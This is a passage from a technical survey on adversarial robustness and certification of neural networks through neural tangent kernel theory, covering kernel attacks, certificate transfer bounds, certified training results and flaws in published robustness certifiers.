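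It's also unclear how much of the gain over the interpolant comes from the separate weights. If all the parameters equal the same number t, the Adv-NTK model is an ordinary network stopped at time t. Fu and Wang compare Adv-NTK only with the fully trained interpolant, which other results suggest is less robust than an early-stopped network. A fairer baseline would use one stopping time for the whole network, chosen by testing on the same attacked validation images.

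The results only partly support the explanation of robust overfitting. In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under attack rose quickly and then fell slowly, as the theory predicts. But the finite three-layer network still had 31% accuracy at the end, compared with 10% for the interpolant, so it was far from matching an ordinarily trained model.

All these accuracies were measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds on the share of images classified robustly. Chen and colleagues' method of bounding each kernel value would also work with Adv-NTK's coefficients, but would need bounds for the deeper kernels used here.

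### Penalising the input gradient

Adversarial training requires a new attack at every step, while a gradient penalty requires none. Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, study the objective

(1/2N) Σᵢ [ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² ],

where the sum runs over N training examples and the gradient is with respect to the input. Like the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser, the penalty acts only at the training inputs.

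At initialisation, an infinitely wide network is a Gaussian process. Kim and Yang prove that the network's output and its d input derivatives together also form a Gaussian process. Its covariances follow from the NNGP kernel K by differentiation:

- The covariance between the output at x and the output at x′ is K(x, x′).
- The covariance between the output at x and a derivative at x′ is ∂K/∂x′ⱼ.
- The covariance between a derivative at x and a derivative at x′ is ∂²K/∂xᵢ∂x′ⱼ.

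The NTK extends in the same way. The extended kernel, called the Jacobian NTK, has (d + 1)² entries for each pair of inputs, consisting of Θ and its first and mixed second derivatives. The theory requires an activation with smooth derivatives. ReLU doesn't qualify, because its NTK has a kink at each training input, where the penalty requires a gradient.

Kim and Yang prove that the extended kernel stays almost constant during training if the network is wide enough and the kernel matrix has no zero eigenvalue. If the initial output is close to zero, the trained network approaches

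f(x) = Θ_λ(x, X) Θ_λ(X, X)⁻¹ **y**.

Here Θ_λ is the extended kernel with each derivative scaled by √λ, and **y** contains each example's label followed by d zeros. The zeros are targets for the derivatives, so the trained network fits every label exactly and has zero gradient at every training input.

The factors of √λ cancel because the derivative targets are zero, so the final predictor is the same for every positive λ. A smaller λ makes the network take longer to flatten at the training inputs, so the choice of λ matters only if training stops early.

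Flatness at the training inputs doesn't guarantee a large radius at a test input. Suppose two neighbouring training points in one dimension have labels −1 and +1. A cubic curve that joins them and is flat at both ends crosses zero at the same place as a straight line, but is 1.5 times as steep there.

Fitting d derivatives as well as a label for each of N examples also makes the kernel matrix much larger. It has N(d + 1) rows, or about 47 million for the MNIST training set. Kim and Yang trained on a dataset of Algerian forest fires with 224 examples and 11 input variables, which gives 2,688 rows.

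In their tests, the smallest eigenvalue was positive only for networks with at least 11 layers using the GeLU activation, or at least 6 layers using the error function. The ordinary NTK matrix met the condition at every depth. They conjecture that flattening the function at every training input requires the extra flexibility of a deep network.

Other experiments supported the limits but could not fully confirm them. On synthetic inputs, the kernels of untrained networks approached their predicted values as the width grew from 64 to 8,192. On the forest-fire data, the kernel changed less during training when the network was wider. But even at the largest width, the distance from the limiting kernel was greater than that kernel's smallest eigenvalue, so the network could still have been far from the predicted behaviour. Kim and Yang roughly estimate that the proof requires a width of order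 N²(ln N)^(12L) for N examples and L hidden layers, which is unattainable here because it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ for 224 examples and 11 layers.

To examine robustness, they split the predictor into one feature for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, as Tsilivis and Kempe had done for the ordinary NTK. They found that features more accurate on clean data also tended to be more accurate on perturbed data when the penalty was used, but found little or no such relationship without it.

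This is weak evidence of robustness because the perturbations came from a one-step attack on the predictor without the penalty, and an attack designed for the penalised predictor might do more damage. Kim and Yang didn't compute certified radii, but the kernel is smooth, so Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient certificate would apply with a bound on the predictor's gradient over a ball.

### Kernel attacks on finite networks

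If a wide network behaves like its NTK machine, a perturbation that makes the kernel machine misclassify an input should make the network misclassify it too. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by training the hidden layer of two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. They used all ten MNIST digits, with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3, and the car and aeroplane classes of CIFAR-10, with perturbations of size 8/255.

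Throughout training, the network's loss gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel predicted. Perturbations computed from the kernel reduced the network's accuracy about as much as those computed from the network itself. On CIFAR-10, both attacks eventually brought accuracy down to zero. The kernel attack needs only the architecture and the training data, so an attacker could prepare it before the network is trained.

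Tsilivis and Kempe kept the networks in the experiment close to the kernel regime. They started the hidden weights at a hundredth of their usual size in the NTK parameterisation and subtracted the initial output from their measurements. A larger initial output would add a random gradient that the kernel attack doesn't take into account.

### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Networks trained with ordinary settings leave the kernel regime, so Tsilivis and Kempe also measured how the NTK changes during adversarial training. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with and without 20-step PGD attacks, and recomputed the kernel matrix of a fixed batch of images as training progressed. They measured the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores differences in overall scale.

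The kernel rotated further in adversarial training than in standard training, but it stabilized after a few epochs, whereas in standard training it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. Adversarial training also concentrated more of the kernel's squared eigenvalues in the top 20. The top features tend to be the most robust, so this suggests that the adversarially trained network relies more on robust features. Fu and Wang cite a 2022 study by Loo and colleagues that also found rapid convergence to a kernel encoding robust features.

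The kernel's early rotation is a problem for theories that fix the kernel at initialisation. Tsilivis and Kempe measured its effect by replacing the CIFAR-10 network with its linearisation after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and continuing adversarial training. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with the full network. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. A fixed kernel may therefore describe the later part of adversarial training fairly well, provided it is the kernel the network has learned by then.

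## From the infinite-width certificate to a finite trained network

The kernel certificates bound g, the kernel machine that a network becomes at infinite width. A network in use is finite, and its output f differs from g. Whether a certificate for g also covers f depends on how much f and g can differ, and at which inputs.

### The transfer condition

If the trained network f and the kernel machine g satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the perturbation ball, then f(x) is at least g(x) − ε throughout the ball. When g is positive at the test input, a certificate that g stays above ε on the ball therefore proves that f stays positive and its prediction can't change. With one output per class, each within ε of its kernel counterpart, the difference between two outputs can shrink by up to 2ε, so the kernel machine's output for the predicted class must exceed every other output by more than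 2ε throughout the ball.

The bound on the gap between f and g must hold over the whole ball. The two can agree closely at the test input and still differ at nearby inputs, and an attacker will look for the one where they differ most.

In the earlier example with two training points, Chen and colleagues' interval certificate gives a lower bound on g that starts at 0.84 and falls to zero at a perturbation size of 0.24. For a finite network within ε of g, the certified radius is the smaller perturbation size at which that bound falls to ε.

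| Gap ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified ℓ∞ radius for f | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

A loose certificate makes the loss worse. At ε = 0.4, the exact minimum of g over the ball would certify a radius of 0.39 instead of 0.11.

### The published finite-width bound

Chen and colleagues bound the gap in their Theorem 3.5. They assume gradient flow with a penalty of strength λ, weights that stay within a distance R of their initial values, and a loss with two properties. Its slope never exceeds ρ, and the slope changes by at most β times any change in the output. For a network with L hidden layers of width at least m, trained on n examples, the gap at a test input x is then, with high probability,

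|f(x) − g(x)| = O( exp(β‖Θ̂(X, x)‖) · R^(3L+1) · ρ n ln m / (λ√m) ),

where Θ̂(X, x) lists the network's tangent-kernel values between x and the training points at initialisation.

This falls short of the transfer condition because it concerns one test input, fixed in advance. An attacker chooses x after seeing the network.

The conditions on the loss also exclude most of these models. The slope of the hinge loss jumps, and the slope of the squared error is unbounded. Of the penalised losses that Chen and colleagues list, only the logistic loss meets both conditions, but their certified radii are for SVMs and KRR, whose losses each fail one. Proving that the outputs stay bounded during training would probably allow the squared error to be included. The minimum-norm interpolant has λ = 0, where the bound is infinite.

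The proof also requires twice-differentiable layers, but the certificate is for ReLU networks. The g in Theorem 3.5 uses the finite network's own kernel at initialisation, which is random, while the certificate uses the limiting kernel. A complete argument would also have to bound the difference between these two kernel machines.

The exponential factor comes from a step that doesn't hold in general. Let u(T) be the gap on the training set at time T, a the product of β and the norm of the kernel matrix, and b a bound on the effect of the kernel's drift. The proof establishes

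u(T) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ exp(−λ(T − t)) (a·u(t) + b) dt

and then applies Grönwall's inequality, a standard tool for such integrals, to get a factor of about exp(a/λ). (The theorem drops the 1/λ.) But Grönwall's inequality in that form requires a weight on u(t) that doesn't depend on the final time T, and this one does. With a = 2 and λ = b = 1, the function u(T) = exp(T) − 1 satisfies the integral inequality exactly. At T = 3 it equals 19, while the claimed bound is 6.4. The correct factor grows exponentially with training time whenever a exceeds λ. The proof for a test input has another gap, because the integral it bounds contains the errors on the training set, which bring their own, larger factor with them.

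Even as printed, that larger factor is at least about 10²¹ for the logistic loss (β = ¼) on the 12,665 MNIST images of zeros and ones. This follows from the norm of the kernel matrix, which is at least about 200 for these images with pixels between 0 and 1.

Convexity offers a way to remove it from the training-set bound. All the losses on the list are convex, so wherever f exceeds g, the loss pushes f down at least as hard as it pushes g, which draws the two together. If one measures the vector of gaps e by √(eᵀΘ̂⁻¹e), where Θ̂ is the initial kernel matrix, this pull can only help, and what remains is

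‖f − g‖ ≤ √κ · ρ√n · D/λ.

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̂, and D is the largest change in the kernel matrix during training. The argument doesn't require a smooth slope, so it covers the hinge loss too.

The other factors still make the required width impractical. At the SVM's λ of 0.064, n/λ is about 200,000. Even with every remaining factor in Theorem 3.5 set to 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require about 5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the outputs of networks with 10,000 units closely followed the SVM's, so the true gap is probably far smaller than the theorem's bound.

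### What a usable bound would need

The usual way to extend a bound from single inputs to a ball is to cover the ball with a fine grid. Between grid points, f − g changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times the spacing. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the chance of failure at each point has to be exponentially small, which requires a wider network. The bound would also need explicit constants in place of O(·) and have to allow for gradient descent with finite steps.

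Hou, Peng and Yang bound the distance between a finite network and the NTK formula, though the bound shrinks very slowly with width. Their result doesn't cover the SVM either, because it applies to squared error without a penalty.

One could instead measure the gap after training, but sampling inputs from the ball gives only a lower bound on the largest gap. Proving an upper bound would require a verifier that can bound f − g over the ball. Such a verifier could usually bound f directly, making the kernel machine unnecessary. Certifying f through g is therefore useful only if ε can be derived from theory.

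Chen and colleagues also prove a formula that holds at any width. If the loss slope at each training point keeps its sign throughout training, the network's output at time T is exactly

f(x) = exp(−λT) f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K̃(x, xᵢ), with each aᵢ equal to 1 or −1.

K̃ averages the network's tangent kernel over training, weighted by the size of the loss slope. Using K̃ removes ε, but K̃ has no closed form, and certifying f with it would require bounding a finite network's tangent kernel over the ball at every moment of training.

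### Robust networks outside the kernel regime

The results so far assume that the network stays near its kernel machine. But Tsilivis and Kempe measured the kernel rotating early in adversarial training, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that on some data a robust network has to leave the kernel regime.

Their inputs follow a sparse coding model, x = **M**z + noise. The columns of the d × d matrix **M** are orthogonal patterns, and z determines how much of each pattern is present. Only about k of the d entries of z are non-zero, where k is less than √d, and every non-zero entry has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of ⟨w\*, z⟩, where all the entries of w\* have similar size, so a linear classifier can separate the classes.

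They prove three results about this task:

- A two-layer ReLU network trained on clean data becomes almost perfectly accurate but has almost no accuracy under small perturbations, even with unlimited data and weight decay.
- Adversarial training with a simple gradient attack makes the same network almost perfectly accurate against every perturbation of that size.
- No linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or model built on the network's NTK achieves meaningful accuracy under those perturbations, whatever algorithm fits it.

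In the linear case, the output ⟨w\*, z⟩ is of order 1, but w\* has length of order √d, so a perturbation of length about 1/√d can change the sign. This perturbation adds a tiny amount of every pattern. For d = 10,000 and k = 99, it changes each entry of z by about 0.0001, while the smallest genuine signal is about 0.1. A ReLU neuron with a threshold can set anything far below 0.1 to zero. A linear model responds in proportion to every change, however small, and Allen-Zhu and Li's intuition is that NTK models also can't set weak signals to zero.

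Clean training fails for a related reason. Gradient descent gives each neuron a small component along the average of many patterns, which they call a dense mixture. Sparse inputs hardly activate this component, so clean accuracy doesn't suffer, but an attacker can activate it. Adversarial training mostly removes these mixtures and leaves the rest of each neuron's weights alone. They found the same pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, where most neurons ended up nearly uncorrelated with their initial weights, but the cleanly and adversarially trained versions of a neuron were similar. For ResNet-34, this modest change raised robust accuracy from zero to above 42%, while clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%.

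The transfer condition also applies in reverse. If an adversarially trained network f stays above ε on a ball, and an NTK machine stays within ε of f there, then the machine is also robust on that ball. NTK machines are not robust on this data, so for most inputs the gap between f and the machine must exceed f's margin somewhere in the ball. Tighter bounds therefore would not produce a useful kernel certificate for such a network.

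The proof of the separation covers only two-layer networks and this model of the data. The separation probably doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust function exists in the NTK's feature space, since they allow that function's norm to grow exponentially with the dimension.

### Certifying the finite network directly

The alternative is to certify f itself, and to train it so that the certificate is tight. Certified training with interval bound propagation (IBP) minimises the loss at the worst output that the interval bounds allow. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss reaches zero training error, measured with the IBP bounds, if the network is wide enough and the perturbation radius is small enough.

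The permitted radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³) for d input dimensions and n examples. For the MNIST zeros and ones, that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, multiplied by an unknown constant and by the squares of the failure probability and the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix. The proof doesn't cover larger radii at any width. This may be because a radius r lowers the IBP bound on the network's output at initialisation by about 0.4·d·r·√m. To make up for this, each of the m neurons has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, whereas the kernel regime requires movements of order 1/√m.

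Certified training works at radii that people care about. The table gives recent results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that are certified as robust. The first six rows come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which introduces AD-CERT and compares it with earlier methods. The last three come from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025).

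| Dataset | Norm and radius | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 0.3 | Lipschitz bound | 98.4% | 95.40% |
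| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2, 0.25 | Lipschitz bound | 89.1% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.141 | Lipschitz bound | 57.7% | 35.95% |

On MNIST, plain IBP is within 0.3 points of the newer method, but on CIFAR-10 it is nine points behind. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tunes each method for both clean and certified accuracy and finds that the best method depends on how much clean accuracy one wants to keep. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) considers Lipschitz-based methods clearly the best at the larger CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

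Those methods build a network with a known global Lipschitz constant L, so computing a certified ℓ2 radius takes only one pass through the network. The radius is the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to keep L at 1. A penalty can pull each weight matrix towards orthogonality, though only approximately. A formula can turn any unconstrained parameters into a matrix that never stretches its input. The optimiser can also be restricted to the set of orthogonal matrices. The training loss must also reward large leads, because every certified radius can be close to zero even when L is small.

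The same bound would be poor for a network in the kernel regime. With a million hidden units and 784 pixels in the NTK parameterisation, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is about 37 at initialisation, while the gradient at a typical input has length about 0.7. The product grows as √m, where m is the width, so this certificate weakens with width at the same rate as IBP. Constrained training avoids the problem by moving the weights away from their random values.

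The dense networks in the last three rows are simple. A 2024 method that Tobler and colleagues cite uses a more advanced architecture and reaches 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Transformers remain difficult to certify because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

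Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. Its certified radius depends only on how the classifier labels noisy copies of the input, so the radius doesn't loosen as the network gets wider, and one could apply the method to either f or g. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and it holds only with a chosen level of confidence, which takes more noisy copies to raise.

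Chen and colleagues' kernel radii are far smaller than these in the ℓ∞ norm, but closer in ℓ2. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the average radius converts to 0.22 in ℓ2 for the NTK SVM and 0.73 for KRR with λ = 1000. Tobler and colleagues' MNIST network, which has the harder task of classifying all ten digits, is certified at radius 0.3 for nearly 96% of images. Attacks on that network show that the share of images that are robust at this radius is at most 1.72 percentage points above the certified share.

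### When the certifier itself is wrong

A certificate is a proof only if the program computes what the theorem requires. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier for Lipschitz-constrained networks, released by Leino and colleagues in 2021, and found three flaws that an attacker could exploit:

1. **Underestimated constants.** To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before normalising it. For layers with small weights, this made the Lipschitz constant come out too small.
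2. **Ties.** The code certified any output whose entries were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
3. **Rounding.** With extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic gave a Lipschitz constant of zero, which certifies everything.

To show the effect of the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no robust training, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded within that radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The method's design is also flawed because it approaches each layer's constant from below and may stop too early. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the constant from above,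 uses exact fractions, and comes with a machine-checked proof of the code.

Even that proof assumed that the network computes with exact real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that the verified certifier approved but that the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, classified differently after a tiny change. For normally trained networks, these failures occurred at radii of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the standard radii found none among 8-bit test images. An attacker who controls the weights can cause failures at larger radii. Murray added huge biases to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer, which amplified the rounding errors about a millionfold. The MNIST network remained 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, at least 24 of them wrongly.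 On CIFAR-10, it wrongly approved at least 370 images, or 7.9% of those approved.

Murray's remedy has the same form as the transfer condition. It keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounds how much rounding can change the outputs at any input in the ball. Here the bound is practical because one can add up the rounding errors layer by layer.

Kernel certificates need the same treatment, and cancellation makes them more vulnerable to rounding error. Adding 12,665 terms in 32-bit arithmetic can produce an error of up to about 0.08% of the sum of their absolute values. For the NTK interpolant on MNIST, that sum is more than 2,000 times the output, so the worst-case error is about 1.5 times the output, too large for any certificate to hold. In 64-bit arithmetic, the worst-case error is a few billionths of the output. Because the ReLU NTK has a kink where two inputs align,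 a 32-bit rounding error in the cosine of nearly aligned inputs can also cause a relative error almost a thousand times as large in the kernel value.

Rounding every bound outwards, as SAVer does, accounts for rounding errors in the certifier's own arithmetic but not for errors in the coefficients. When the kernel matrix is nearly singular, a floating-point solver can return coefficients far from the exact ones. A certificate computed from them is valid for the kernel machine that uses them, but the infinitely wide network corresponds to the exact solution, which may define a different function.
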